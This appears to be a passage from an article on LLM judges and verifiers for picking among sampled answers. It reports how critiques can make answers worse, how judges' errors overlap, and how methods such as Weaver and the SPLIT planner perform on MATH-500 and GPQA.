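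No judge's critiques, not even the 70B judge's, gave a useful improvement over both the greedy answer and the judge's ordinary choice from ten answers, so the problem isn't limited to small critics. Instruction following suffered most, with losses of up to 10%. However, the benchmark's summary scores don't rank critics fairly, because a judge that is good at picking answers has a harder baseline to beat.

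The targets often changed very little. Llama-3.1-8B went through many more rounds of revision than the three larger targets, but its final choice was still most often its original answer. After reading more than 100 revisions, the researchers found that critiques focused too much on style. Some judges praised clear explanations that contained real mistakes. Others complained about minor style issues in correct answers. These complaints led to pointless changes and sometimes to wrong answers, and as with any corrector, this harm can outweigh the benefit of the corrections.

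### Combining weak judges

Several small verifiers together might have a higher ceiling than one. In the example with a 19% ceiling, suppose the system accepts an answer only when three such verifiers approve it. If their mistakes are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 4.5, and the ceiling rises to 83%. The three together accept only 73% of correct answers, but more sampling can make up for this. If all three always make the same mistakes, the ceiling stays at 19%.

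Real judges' errors overlap, but not completely. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems. For a third of these answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer. Judges accepted 51% of the answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer only about 15% of the time.

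Calling these judges more times didn't help on MATH-500. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of correct answers accepted by proportionally less, from 93.1% to 95.5%. Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when they raise the acceptance rate proportionally more for wrong answers than for correct ones. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

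Weaver, a method from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines many imperfect verifiers into a single score. The paper fits curves to accuracy as the number of samples grows. For an 8B model on college-level questions, the curve levels off at 84% for Weaver and 72% for a majority vote. With enough samples, at least one would be correct on 99% of questions, so Weaver closes a little under half of the gap between majority voting and that ceiling. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the curve levels off at 69% for Weaver and 72% for a naive ensemble. These levels are extrapolations, but they suggest that much of the benefit can come simply from using several verifiers.

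In Iyengar's tests of the combined score, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. But on GPQA, it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge call (46% to 49%). The verifiers in this pool weren't chosen to be small, so the results don't show how well small verifiers alone would do with a large target.

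Iyengar recommends measuring a verifier's errors on a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers to each of a set of problems, before deciding how to use the verifier. His planner, SPLIT, uses the pilot to choose how many samples to draw, which models to draw them from and how much to verify. On new problems, SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. A developer who replaces the target model needs a new pilot, because the old one measured how well the verifier catches the previous model's mistakes.
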